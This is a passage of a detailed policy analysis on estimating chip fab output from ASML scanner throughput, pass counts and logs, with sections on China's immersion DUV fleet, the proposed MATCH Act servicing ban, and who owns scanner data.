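The terms before the division sign multiply to give the number of passes. Inspectors with a reliable wafer count from each scanner would already have that number and would need only the passes per wafer. Without the counts, they would also have to estimate the speed and utilisation.

Wafer counts have to be calculated separately for EUV and DUV scanners. An advanced wafer goes through both, and DUV machines still print most of a chip's layers, according to ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025. An inspector who counts EUV passes has to divide by the number of EUV passes per wafer, leaving out DUV passes, to get the number of wafers.

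### Rated speeds

ASML rates each model in wafers per hour. The EUV ratings below come from the same report. The immersion ratings come from Raaijmakers (2021) in the Dutch trade magazine Bits&Chips and from Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*.

| Scanner | Type | Rated wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|
| NXE:3600D | EUV | 160 |
| NXE:3800E | EUV | 220, or 230 after an upgrade |
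| EXE:5200B | EUV, 0.55 numerical aperture | 175 |
| NXT:2000i | Immersion DUV | 275 |
| NXT:2050i | Immersion DUV | 295 |
| Current flagship | Immersion DUV | 330 |

The ratings assume favourable conditions. For standard EUV scanners, Maas and colleagues list these conditions as 96 full-sized fields on each wafer, a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre and a clean collector. A fab's own layers may need a higher dose, which slows the scanner. ASML specifies that an older EUV model, the NXE:3400C, processes 170 wafers an hour at 20 millijoules but only 135 at 30. The higher dose increases the time per wafer from about 21.2 seconds to 26.7. If every further 10 millijoules added the same 5.5 seconds, a layer that needed 60 would run at about 83 wafers an hour.

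A model name doesn't determine the rating either, because two scanners with the same name may have different top speeds. ASML's *Transcript investor call Q1 2026* (2026) records that the company offered the 230-wafer upgrade to every NXE:3800E owner in April 2026. Fabs are also still buying the older, slower D model, which might make up about 20 per cent of the year's EUV shipments, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026).

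### How much of the rating fabs use

Few scanners get close to their ratings for long. An NXE:3600D running at full speed without a pause would expose 3,840 wafers a day. The best week Maas and colleagues report for a single machine in 2022 averaged just over 2,900 a day, or 76 per cent of that rate. The fleet averaged roughly 900 per machine, about a quarter of it. Measured against its own machines' ratings, the fleet's share was somewhat higher, because many of them were older models with lower ratings.

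Fabs have probably improved since then. According to TSMC figures compiled in AnandTech's *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success*, each of the company's EUV machines exposed twice as many wafers a day in 2023 as in 2019. A forecast by an ASML executive also points to busier machines. Harchandani (2024), in *End Markets, Wafer Demand and Lithography Spending*, expected chipmakers to start about 700,000 advanced logic wafers a month in 2025, with an average of around 20 EUV exposures each. (Logic chips process data rather than store it.) That makes about 14 million exposures a month, or about 1,500 a day for each of roughly 300 machines, not counting memory chips.

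Immersion scanners are a more mature technology and expose many more wafers a day. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* says the latest models have exposed more than 6,000 in a day, about 76 per cent of what a scanner rated at 330 an hour could expose running nonstop. This too is a peak figure, and an ordinary day's count would be lower.

Estimates that use availability in place of utilisation, because ASML publishes it, can greatly overstate how many wafers a machine processes. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* gives an uptime of more than 97 per cent for that immersion model. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (2023), an essay that estimates how many chips AI would need, multiplied 160 wafers an hour by 84 per cent uptime, divided by 20 EUV steps and got about 60,000 wafers a year for each machine. At the average pace of the 2022 fleet, each machine would have processed only about 16,000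 a year.

### Passes per wafer

The number of EUV passes depends on the process, the fixed sequence of steps a fab uses to make a generation of chips. TSMC's 5-nanometre process uses up to 14 EUV layers, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update*. AnandTech's *TSMC Details 3nm Evolution* reports that TSMC's first 3-nanometre process uses up to 25, some of them printed with two exposures. A cheaper version, N3E, uses fewer EUV layers and no double exposures. Both versions are called "3-nanometre", so a declaration that gave only that name would not establish the number of EUV passes.

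Samsung's 3-nanometre process has 20 EUV mask layers and its 2-nanometre process will have in the high twenties, according to TrendForce's *Samsung's 2nm Node Will Reportedly Feature 30% More EUV Layers* (2024). If a fab runs two processes on the same scanners, inspectors need the average number of passes per wafer, weighted by how many wafers start on each process. A fab that starts 30,000 wafers at 14 passes and 20,000 at 25 passes averages 18.4.

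Published averages also need careful reading. Harchandani expects advanced logic wafers to need 25 to 30 EUV exposures by 2030, but he counts each exposure on a 0.55-aperture machine as two standard ones. He expects four to six of these 0.55-aperture exposures per wafer, so the actual number of passes would be nearer 20 to 25. The newer machines can also reduce the number of passes. ASML (2026) told investors that customers have talked of replacing three masks with one.

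Two wafers carrying the same product may take different routes. Intel has qualified some layers of its 18A process for both kinds of EUV scanner, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), so the fab can presumably use whichever is free. A declaration would therefore have to give the passes on each type of scanner and how often the fab uses each route.

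### Ten EUV scanners for a month

Take a fab with ten NXE:3800E scanners rated at 220 wafers an hour. Over a 30-day month, at 70 per cent utilisation and 20 passes per wafer, the calculation is:

10 × 220 × 720 × 0.70 = 1,108,800 passes

1,108,800 ÷ 20 = 55,440 wafer starts

The 70 per cent figure is generous because it is based on scanners printing at their full rated speed whenever they are productive. It works out at nearly 3,700 passes per machine per day, more than any machine achieved in 2022. The NXE:3800E is a faster model, but 55,000 wafers is still closer to such a fab's output in a good month than to its usual output.

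This table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Wafer starts | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55,440 | |
| 9 machines | 49,896 | −10% |
| 160 wafers an hour | 40,320 | −27% |
| 230 wafers an hour | 57,960 | +5% |
| A 28-day month | 51,744 | −7% |
| 50% utilisation | 39,600 | −29% |
| 80% utilisation | 63,360 | +14% |
| 14 passes per wafer | 79,200 | +43% |
| 25 passes per wafer | 44,352 | −20% |

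The errors compound. At 160 wafers an hour, 50 per cent utilisation and 25 passes per wafer, the fab starts about 23,000 wafers. At 230 wafers an hour, 80 per cent utilisation and 14 passes, it starts about 95,000. An inspectorate that knew only the number of machines could not tell these two fabs apart, even though one starts about four times as many wafers as the other.

Wafer counts from the scanners would remove the uncertainty about speed and utilisation. The number of passes per wafer would still be uncertain, and a range of 14 to 25 would give between 44,000 and 79,000 wafers. Once inspectors have the counts, knowing which process the fab runs would help them more than any further data on machine time.

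### A declaration that looks too low

Suppose the scanners' counts confirm the 1,108,800 passes, but the fab declares only 40,000 wafer starts. That implies nearly 28 passes per wafer. If inspectors had expected 20, the declared wafers would account for 800,000 passes. The other 308,800 passes would be enough for 15,440 more wafers.

The fab's process might have more layers than the inspectors thought. Twenty-eight layers would be high for a 3-nanometre process but normal for Samsung's 2-nanometre one.

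Rework is a weaker explanation. When a layer prints badly, the fab can strip the resist and expose the wafer again. Repeating 2 per cent (an invented but reasonable figure) of the 800,000 passes would explain 16,000 of the missing 308,800. To explain them all, the fab would have to repeat nearly two passes in five, and a fab with that much trouble would probably have stopped production to find the cause.

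Test wafers would have to make up 28 per cent of all passes. That share is hard to believe for a mature fab but quite possible for a new one. Intel has processed more than a million wafers on its 0.55-aperture machines, and ASML includes tool certification, testing and research in that total along with production.

Timing could also produce the gap. A wafer can take up to six months to become finished chips, so many of this month's passes belong to wafers that the fab started earlier. If the fab had been starting 55,440 wafers a month and had just cut back to 40,000, its scanners would still be busy with the older wafers. Several months of figures would show whether this had happened. A growing fab is harder to check. Its new wafers have not yet made most of their passes, so the count looks low for the number of starts, and some undeclared wafers could go unnoticed.

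Alternatively, the fab may be hiding wafers. A careful cheat would combine several excuses. It might claim 22 layers, 2 per cent rework, and tests amounting to 10 per cent of all passes. Together these would account for all but about 100,000 passes, leaving inspectors to dispute 4,560 wafers instead of 15,440.

Inspectors could test the claim about layers most directly by following some declared wafers through the fab and counting their visits to an EUV scanner. If the wafers make 20 visits, the process does not have 28 layers. The test would take weeks or months, and inspectors would have to mark the wafers, with the fab's permission, or trust their identifiers.

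Logs that identified each layer would be quicker. Every production wafer needs each exposure step once, apart from rework, so the number of passes at a single step is close to the number of wafers. Each step would show about 39,600 passes if the process had 28 steps, or about 55,440 if it had 20. A fab could invent eight layers and spread the extra passes among them, but then the wafers that the inspectors followed would have to visit the scanner for layers that did not exist.

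The immersion scanners provide another check. Suppose each wafer also needs 40 immersion passes. If the fab secretly started 55,440 wafers, its immersion scanners would have made about 2.2 million passes, or 55 for each declared wafer. The EUV and immersion counts would then both be 39 per cent too high. A fab that instead used eight more EUV layers than expected should, if anything, need fewer immersion passes, because chipmakers adopt EUV largely to avoid repeated immersion exposures. Timing could also raise both counts, so inspectors would have to rule that out first.

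### A fab that relies on multipatterning

The number of passes per wafer is more uncertain for a fab without EUV. In *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, say a 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps. A fab using immersion scanners must double or quadruple the exposures for the dozen or so most critical layers. They estimate that Chinese fabs use one and a half to two times as many scanner hours per wafer as TSMC does with EUV.

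Ten immersion scanners, each rated at 295 wafers an hour and running at 70 per cent utilisation, make 1,486,800 wafer passes in a 30-day month. Suppose the fab prints 30 layers (an invented figure) on them and leaves the coarser layers to simpler DUV machines. If 12 of the 30 layers need two exposures each and the rest need one, each wafer takes 42 passes and the fab starts 35,400 wafers a month. If those 12 layers need four exposures each, a wafer takes 66 passes and the fab starts about 22,500 a month.

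Now suppose the fab declares 25,000 wafers a month. That implies about 59 passes per wafer, which is well within that range. If each wafer actually took 42 passes, the fab would be hiding 10,400 wafers a month, and its account of its process would still be plausible.

A "quadrupled" layer does not always need four exposures, because a fab that multiplies its lines by growing films on them needs fewer. Inspectors would have to learn which method the fab used for each critical layer, perhaps from its deposition and etching records. They would also have to separate out older chips made on the same scanners, because those chips need fewer passes and a dishonest fab could attribute excess scanner hours to them.

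### From wafers to AI chips

Nvidia's H100 processor is about 814 square millimetres. That is close to the largest chip a standard scanner can print in one exposure, since the maximum field of 26 by 33 millimetres covers 858. A common approximation gives the number of complete chips, or dies, on a round wafer:

dies ≈ π × (diameter ÷ 2)² ÷ area − π × diameter ÷ √(2 × area)

The first term divides the wafer's area by the chip's. The second subtracts the incomplete chips around the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer and an 814-square-millimetre chip, the result is 86.8 − 23.4, or about 63 candidate chips, some of which will not work.

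The same wafer would hold about 614 candidate phone chips of 13 by 8 millimetres. Eight of them fit in one field, so the scanner would need no more exposures than it does for the large chip.

If the fab with ten EUV scanners made only the large chip, its 55,440 wafers would carry about 3.5 million candidates a month, while the 40,000 declared wafers would carry 2.5 million. The discrepancy in passes per wafer could therefore amount to nearly a million candidate AI chips a month. The candidate count is a fairly firm ceiling, because even a very good fab can't get more than 63 of these chips from a wafer.

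### Why the scanner does not reveal the product

AI accelerators and phone processors both need very large numbers of small, fast, power-efficient transistors. Developing a process is so expensive that a contract chipmaker wants to sell it to as many customers as possible. The H100 and several generations of iPhone processor come from the same family of TSMC processes. AnandTech's *TSMC* notes that Apple's M4 uses N3E, one of TSMC's newer processes. SemiAnalysis reported rumours that designers of graphics processors and custom chips would choose either N3E or the 5-nanometre family.

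AI accelerators and phone chips differ mainly in how they arrange transistors and wires. An accelerator repeats the same arithmetic circuits many times, while a phone chip combines several quite different kinds of processor. The masks define the arrangement, so a fab can switch products by loading another set and keep using the same scanner, resist and sequence of layers. The number of exposure passes would hardly change.

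Field layout gives a partial clue because small fields in a log can rule out a large chip, but only on a standard scanner. On a 0.55-aperture machine the field is half as large, so the fab would have to join two exposures to print the same chip. Intel offers such stitching. A designer can also divide an AI processor into several smaller chips and connect them in the package, so an inspector who looked only for huge chips would miss that processor and might instead suspect a large chip for network equipment.

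Dose is less useful for identifying products because it depends mostly on the layer and its resist, which a phone chip and an AI chip made by the same process may share. It could still help check the pass count. If the fab claimed 28 EUV layers but the log contained only 20 repeating combinations of dose and settings, inspectors would have a good reason to ask about the other eight layers.

Mask identifiers could contribute the most, even if they were meaningless names. Each product has its own set of masks, and the wafers in a lot are normally exposed with only that set. By grouping masks that repeatedly appear with the same lots, an analyst could work out that the fab was making, say, five products and had used 22,000 wafers for one of them. Inspectors could then identify the chips by examining a few finished wafers of each product instead of all 55,000. The method fails if the fab uses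 one set of names for two products, so inspectors would still need to make surprise checks of the masks themselves.

### What happens after exposure

The scanner also cannot determine how many chips work. A simple model assumes that defects fall randomly on the wafer and that one defect ruins a chip:

yield = e^(−defects per square centimetre × chip area)

At an assumed 0.1 defects per square centimetre, the yield is 90 per cent for the small phone chip and 44 per cent for the 814-square-millimetre chip, or about 28 working large chips per wafer. If the number of defects doubles, the large chip's yield falls to 20 per cent, or 12 working chips per wafer. Chipmakers do better than this model suggests because they can switch off a faulty part of a large processor and still sell it.

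The extra exposures in multipatterning tend to reduce yield. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates as low as 20 per cent for SMIC's 5-nanometre process. SMIC also uses its multipatterned N+3 process to make the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor, so even a process that relies on extra exposures need not be reserved for AI chips.

If a treaty capped the number of finished AI chips, a chipmaker could gain more by lying about yield than by hiding wafers. Suppose it declared all 40,000 wafers honestly but claimed a yield of 20 per cent when the true figure was 44. It would report about 500,000 working chips but have 1.1 million, concealing about 600,000. Hiding 15,440 wafers at the same true yield would conceal only about 430,000. Scanner logs would look the same at either yield, so inspectors would have to examine the results of the electrical tests that come after the last layer, or count the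 chips that the fab sends for packaging and those it scraps.

A working processor needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory, usually made in another company's fab, before it becomes a finished AI accelerator. Harchandani lists six stacks for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and eight for its successor, Blackwell. If a chipmaker had a million working Blackwell-type processors but only four million stacks, it could finish 500,000 accelerators. Its scanners would have recorded the passes for all million processors, and those records wouldn't show that half of them lacked memory.

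ASML's records could also reveal something about memory fabs, which use EUV scanners too, but the pass counts would be no easier to interpret. Harchandani estimates an average of five EUV exposures per memory wafer in 2025, rising to between seven and ten by 2030. Chips from those wafers might go into AI accelerators, ordinary servers or phones.

Packaging often takes place at another site. Since 2025 ASML has also sold a scanner for packaging, the XT:260, which prints coarse patterns over a larger area than the scanners that make the chips. If many packaging plants adopt it, ASML might eventually hold service and telemetry records from those plants. For now most packaging uses other equipment, so an inspectorate that wanted to count finished accelerators would have to do it at the packaging plants.

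## DUV scanners in China and the argument over servicing them

An estimate of a fab's output depends on an accurate list of its scanners and accurate counts from them. Both are hardest to get in China, where chipmakers print advanced chips on immersion DUV scanners. They own several hundred of these machines, and a bill in the US Congress would stop ASML from servicing many of them. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argues that if the company left, it would no longer know what state the machines were in. An inspectorate that relied on ASML for this information would lose it too.

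### How many scanners China has

The broadest count comes from Shen Bo, the head of ASML's China business, who said in 2023 that about 1,400 of the company's DUV lithography and metrology machines were installed in China, TechPowerUp reported. The number that matter for AI is far lower, because metrology machines only measure wafers and many of the DUV scanners are presumably too old for advanced chips. ASML was also aiming for the capacity to build 600 DUV machines a year for the whole world, according to its correction in Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* (2023). The correction says that the plan mentioned in the TechPowerUp article, to install 500 to 600 machines in China by early 2026, was a mistranslation.

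The American Enterprise Institute counted only immersion scanners, and only for 2024. ASML shipped 129 of them worldwide that year, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70 per cent of its immersion sales, which suggests that about 90 went to China. If the 70 per cent is a share of revenue, and Chinese buyers chose cheaper models than other customers did, the true number would be higher.

For the whole fleet, the figures of 300 to 350 that circulated in late 2026 seem to go back to a study by the Center for Technology & Statecraft, an organisation that wants tighter export controls. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) gives the details. The study counted about 343 immersion scanners delivered to China since 2012. Of these, 270 were the NXT:1980i, which is accurate enough for multipatterning, and 28 were two newer models. Chinese companies bought 90 of the NXT:1980i in 2024 and 89 in 2025, by the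 study's estimate, for more than €11.6 billion, or about €65 million each. ASML doesn't publish enough detail to confirm this. (The total of 343 has nothing to do with the 340 EUV machines on ASML's worldwide list, although the numbers are easy to confuse.)

WinFuture adds that it is unclear how many of the more capable scanners are still in use. Other accounts are less careful. The headline *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) suggests that the machines are a reserve. Chiu (2026) writes in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions* that China relies on 343 machines for advanced chipmaking. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous writer who claims 30 years' experience in the field, estimates that 350 are operating. But a delivered scanner might be printing advanced chips, printing ordinary ones, in storage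 or being used for spare parts.

An inspectorate would need to know which, because a handful of scanners can make a great many AI chips. The American Enterprise Institute reports that the Chinese technology company Huawei wanted 1.6 million logic dies in 2026. If each die were as large as Nvidia's H100, a wafer would hold 63. If one in five worked, Huawei would need about 127,000 wafers. At 66 immersion passes per wafer, the higher of the two figures calculated earlier for multipatterning, those wafers would need 8.4 million passes. A scanner rated at 275 wafers an hour and running at 70 per cent utilisation makes about 1.7 million passes a year, so five scanners would be enough.

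The yield and the number of passes are guesses, but even if the true requirement were three times as high, it would be only 15 scanners, less than 5 per cent of the 343. Inspectors could therefore account for 95 per cent of China's immersion scanners and still miss enough to supply Huawei's entire target.

### Why DUV scanners are harder to follow

ASML shipped 374 DUV machines in 2024 alone, more than all the EUV machines it has ever listed, and DUV machines go to many more customers. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that the bans on advanced DUV equipment applied only to particular Chinese companies. It also describes substitute companies that could receive American chipmaking equipment until Washington restricted them too. The buyer named on a delivery record may therefore not be the company that uses the machine.

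Dealers and auction houses also sell used DUV scanners, and independent firms can install some of the older ones, whereas an EUV machine can hardly be moved without ASML's help. ASML might learn of a DUV sale only when the new owner orders a part, and an owner who buys parts elsewhere might never contact the company.

A scanner may no longer match its original specification either. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese fabs are upgrading older DUV machines to improve their stability and throughput, and there is a growing trade in this work. ASML's upgrade orders would show the added capacity only where ASML had supplied the upgrade. For machines upgraded by others, an inspector who relied on the model's rated speed would underestimate their capacity.

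Stored machines are even harder to track because they send no data, wear out no parts and fire no billable pulses. Chinese companies have repeatedly bought machines early to get ahead of new controls. Shen (2023) reported that China imported $2.58 billion worth of Dutch lithography machines in the first seven months of 2023, already more than ASML had forecast for the whole year. If the Center for Technology & Statecraft is right, two-thirds of China's NXT:1980i scanners arrived in 2024 and 2025, and some may still be waiting for a fab.

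ASML's engineers normally install new scanners, so the company should have a good record of which ones it delivered but never set up. An inspectorate would want that list before almost any other record of the Chinese fleet. The list would not include used scanners that a buyer had put into storage.

ASML's records also would not cover machines from other makers. The American Enterprise Institute credits ASML with 90 per cent of immersion shipments worldwide. In Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?*, a supply-chain executive says that most Chinese production lines use ASML or Nikon machines, even if they are older models. According to @lithos_graphein, Nikon's immersion scanners are good but the company cannot get them into advanced fabs, so its machines may matter less in the fabs that make AI chips. Chinese-made immersion scanners are a new gap, with about five planned for 2026 and 20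 for 2027, according to Tom's Hardware.

### Who may service them

The Dutch government controls the sale of these scanners more tightly than their upkeep. It began to require export licences for the NXT:2000i and newer immersion models in 2023. In September 2024 it added the NXT:1980i, a change that the trade minister, Reinette Klever, attributed to technological developments, according to Wccftech's *ASML Will Now Require Dutch License To Ship Older Chip Machines* (2024). The United States had already restricted one version of that model by scrapping the threshold for American components in certain lithography systems, the South China Morning Post reported.

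The Dutch licence requirement still allowed sales of the NXT:1980i, and hardly slowed them if the estimates of 90 deliveries in 2024 and 89 in 2025 are right. The licences should at least have given the Dutch government its own list of what ASML shipped and to whom, which inspectors could compare with the company's.

Who may service a machine in an advanced Chinese fab depends on the nationality of the company and the engineer. American rules restrict the help that "US persons", which include American citizens, permanent residents and companies, may give to these fabs. According to *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, the American equipment makers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials may not service their machines there. ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron may, even if their governments would no longer let them sell the same machine. American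 rules still affect part of ASML's service business. In one advertisement for engineers in China, ASML warns that the job requires access to US-controlled technology and that candidates must be legally authorised to have it.

Washington has been trying to change this for years. Fortune (2024) reported that in April 2024 the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop companies from servicing sensitive machines sold to China before the Dutch controls took effect. Fouquet was still discussing the American demand with a Dutch newspaper that December, according to TrendForce's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet* (2024).

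### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would turn that demand into law. Members of both parties introduced it in the House and the Senate in April 2026. As ChinaTalk describes the early versions, the bill would require future presidents to keep the existing controls on chipmaking equipment, which apply to any advanced fab in China and to SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC by name. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent rules, including a ban on servicing equipment in the covered fabs.

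If they refused, the United States would impose the rules itself through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology. The rule could apply to ASML's scanners because many use lasers from Cymer, ASML's subsidiary in San Diego. A company that broke the rule by continuing to service Chinese fabs could be fined, lose access to American technology and even have assets seized.

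The text has changed since then, and the final version may not restrict servicing. ChinaTalk found the House and Senate bills identical in substance. By 23 November, @lithos_graphein was describing a measure attached to the Senate's version of the annual defence bill that would ban the sale of all immersion scanners to China. He wrote that the Senate version would also cut off servicing, which implies that the House version would not. The two chambers still have to agree on a defence bill. On 4 December the Act was still a proposal, according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

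The Chinese state outlet cited European critics of the bill. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called it "extremely unwise", and the EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said he had serious concerns. The Dutch government had already told Politico that the bill's reach was unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026).

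ChinaTalk recalls that in 1982 the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments ordered the companies to continue, and Washington withdrew its order within months. In ChinaTalk's view, the allies would be less angry this time, because Congress has given them years of warning and the pipeline mattered more to them than equipment sales do. If the Dutch resisted, ASML could receive contradictory orders about who may enter a Chinese fab.

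### The case for leaving and the case for staying

Supporters of a ban argue that China's advanced fabs depend on foreign engineers. The American Enterprise Institute says immersion scanners need specialised maintenance about every six months, often provided on site by ASML, and warns that with this help the fleet could run indefinitely. ChinaTalk describes more constant work, with full-time staff calibrating machines and replacing parts inside the fab. It reports that some experts think all the foreign machines would be inoperable within a year if this work stopped. The Center for Technology & Statecraft would restrict parts and servicing only for advanced fabs, not for those making ordinary chips. Chiu adds that foreign servicing speeds up China's development of its own scanners.

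王 reported that Fouquet answered the demand in November 2026 at an event held by the news organisation Semafor. Fouquet predicted that if ASML left, somebody else would immediately start servicing its machines under another brand. He said this had already happened with other makers' equipment and that the fabs using it were still running. He also argued that export controls need a balance, because a government should not supply a technology too quickly, but a customer refused it altogether will put more effort into developing a replacement.

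ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, had made a similar argument in October, saying the Act would speed up Chinese work on competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). This is the reverse of Chiu's claim. Both effects could be real, since a fab that ASML services is a good place to test a Chinese scanner beside a Dutch one, but losing that service would give the fab a stronger reason to buy the Chinese scanner. Analysts in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* (Liu, 2026) thought ASML's dominance was safe from Chinese competitors unless the United States stepped in, which favours Dassen's argument.

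The most alarmed opponent of the ban is @lithos_graphein, who thinks it would give the Chinese toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna a fleet of scanners worth over $25 billion to take apart and learn from. He considers the scanners' data even more valuable. ASML uses the data to improve its designs, and he says the fabs themselves cannot see it.

IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. With that much at stake, ASML would probably warn against the bill even if its warnings were unsound, so those warnings need independent support.

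### Would the scanners keep running?

Fouquet's prediction looks strongest on staffing. ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron hire field service engineers directly in China, and equipment makers commonly use subcontractors too. If their employer left, these engineers would still live near the fabs, which could offer them higher salaries. The specialists ASML flies in from the Netherlands and elsewhere would be harder to replace, as would the headquarters staff who write the repair procedures and advise on difficult faults.

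Parts are a bigger problem for the fabs. ChinaTalk found the bill too vague to determine whether Cymer and Gigaphoton could still deliver lasers for a scanner that ASML was forbidden to service. If they couldn't, a Chinese company such as Beijing RSLaser might supply replacements. Unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of many parts used in the chip industry. But this doesn't show that China could replace an immersion scanner's lens, or the stage that moves its wafers, to the original precision.

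Other equipment makers' experience gives Fouquet some support. His examples are hard to check, because 王's account names neither the makers nor the fabs. But SMIC has kept making advanced chips under American controls that stop KLA, Lam and Applied Materials from servicing their machines in advanced fabs. It sold 7-nanometre chips in 2022 and has since moved on to a more advanced process, so it evidently found ways to manage without the American engineers.

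Scanners, however, may be harder to replace than other chipmaking machines. Chinese companies make etching and deposition machines that are good enough, or nearly so, for advanced chips, so a fab can replace a failed American machine with a Chinese one. But Chinese companies are expected to make only about five immersion scanners in 2026, while ASML makes about 130 a year. ChinaTalk doubts that a lack of engineers would make fabs stop production, but it says that losing the ASML machines themselves might be a "death knell" for advanced Chinese chipmaking for some years.

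The effect of a ban depends on the share of faults that Chinese engineers could repair. At the invented failure rate from the Taiwan example, 5 per cent a week, about 24 of the 343 scanners would still be running after a year without repairs, which is roughly what the pessimistic experts expect. If local engineers could fix four faults in five, about 203 would still be running, and if they could fix nine in ten, about 264.

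A scanner also becomes less accurate before it stops working, which matters most in multipatterning. The NXT:1980i is rated to align patterns printed on different machines to within 2.5 nanometres. A poorly calibrated scanner could miss that target and still be good enough for older chips, so a servicing ban would probably hurt advanced production first. This seems to be the best argument for a ban, and it holds even if no scanner stops working.

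Even the 24 remaining scanners could print Huawei's 1.6 million dies on the assumptions above, if they were accurate enough and in the right fabs. China could also give its best engineers and scarcest parts to those few machines. A ban would most likely make advanced Chinese chips scarcer and more expensive within a year or two, while leaving China able to make a significant number.

### What ASML would stop knowing

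The "control" that Fouquet said ASML would lose covers two things. One is the ability to withhold service, which gives ASML power only while its customers expect it to keep servicing their machines. A full ban would hurt Chinese fabs for a time, but once they had found other engineers and parts, ASML and Washington would have little left to threaten them with.

The other is knowledge, and Fouquet is probably right about this for the machines that ASML looks after. If ASML left, it would no longer receive service reports, orders for parts or worn chambers from the covered fabs, and those fabs would have little reason to keep its remote link connected. If RSLaser took over the lasers, any monthly pulse count would go to a Chinese company instead of Cymer. ASML would keep its delivery list, but the list would become less accurate each time a fab sold a scanner, moved it or dismantled it for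 parts.

A ban might also make the remaining data easier to falsify. If @lithos_graphein is right that scanners produce data the fab cannot read, a chipmaker would struggle to forge convincing logs today. But a Chinese service company that learned to read the data to repair the machines could also learn to alter it. Inspectors who arrived several years later might find the counters still working but have much less reason to trust them. The claim that fabs cannot read the data comes from one pseudonymous writer, so inspectors would want ASML to confirm it.

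Fouquet claims to know where every EUV machine is, but his reported remarks on servicing in China include no such claim about DUV machines. ASML learns little from servicing about scanners that are in storage, maintained solely by their owners, or resold to buyers it has never dealt with. A chipmaker hiding 15 scanners from an inspectorate would presumably choose them from these groups. ASML's presence would therefore be most useful for measuring how intensively known fabs were operating, and much less useful for finding unknown ones.

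The knowledge also has to reach somebody other than ASML. For example, ASML circulated a paper about EUV machines in Washington that gave the government information the company had gained partly by servicing its machines, but ASML chose what to include and had an obvious motive for sharing it. The House Select Committee on the CCP published figures on equipment makers' sales to restricted Chinese companies, some of them running to April 2025, but sales figures would not show whether a scanner was still in use.

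Neither example involves service records from a Chinese DUV fab. A government may have received such records in private, and a company with thousands of Chinese customers and employees to protect would not publicize that. But the public argument over the MATCH Act relies on an outside estimate of deliveries, although ASML could probably say how many of those scanners it had serviced in the past year. Supporters of a ban can reasonably reply to Fouquet that ASML's knowledge doesn't help them if ASML doesn't share it. An inspectorate would have the same complaint unless it could obtain the records.

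## Who controls the data and how an inspectorate might get it

ASML has the files but could not simply hand them to an inspectorate, because a scanner's records usually contain two companies' secrets. Wafer counts show how a chipmaker runs its fab, and fault codes and sensor readings show how ASML's machine works. Either company may have a legal right to keep its part private, and the law that applies depends largely on where the fab is.

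### Why chipmakers guard the numbers

If the utilisation of a contract chipmaker's scanners fell from 80 to 60 per cent over three months, a customer who knew this would ask for a lower price, because the chipmaker would have idle machines to fill. A trader who knew it could sell the company's shares before it reported its results.

Layer counts help a rival work out how the chipmaker designed its process, and yield reveals what each chip costs to make. If a finished wafer costs $18,000 (an invented figure), each working AI processor costs about $640 when the wafer carries 28 of them and $1,500 when it carries only 12. Scanner logs don't contain the yield, so a leak of ASML's records would not expose it, but an inspectorate that counted finished chips would have to learn it from the chipmaker.

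Chipmakers publish some of these numbers. SMIC reports its overall utilisation every quarter, and TSMC has disclosed how much more productive its EUV machines have become. But the companies choose which figures to release and when, and a company-wide average doesn't show differences between fabs. Chipmakers would probably object most to the release of recent figures for a single fab.

ASML has its own reasons to protect its customers' information. According to its annual report for 2025, its two largest customers provided 38 per cent of that year's sales, and the largest spent €7.8 billion. The company warns that a security breach exposing customers' information could lead to lawsuits and damage its reputation.

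### Whose data they are

The contracts between ASML and chipmakers are private. ASML's *General terms and conditions* cover its purchases from suppliers, not what it may do with a customer's data. An inspectorate would have to read the sales and service contracts to learn what each chipmaker had permitted.

If a contract doesn't cover the data, trade-secret law may still apply. EU law protects secret information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A fab's monthly wafer count probably qualifies. Because ASML is in the Netherlands, even a Taiwanese chipmaker could sue it there for disclosing the count without permission. The protection doesn't apply when EU or national law requires the disclosure.

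The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, has more specific rules for products that collect data about their own use and can transmit them, as a modern scanner does. The chipmaker that owns the scanner is the "user", and ASML would normally be the "data holder". ASML may use the machine's non-personal data only under a contract with the user, and may pass them to others only to fulfil that contract. It also may not use them to study the user's production methods in a way that could harm the user commercially.

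These rules protect users in the EU, such as Intel at its Irish fab, which has EUV scanners, and the chipmakers around Dresden. They don't protect TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea or SMIC in China. Customers in Taiwan, South Korea and China accounted for nearly 80 per cent of ASML's sales in 2025.

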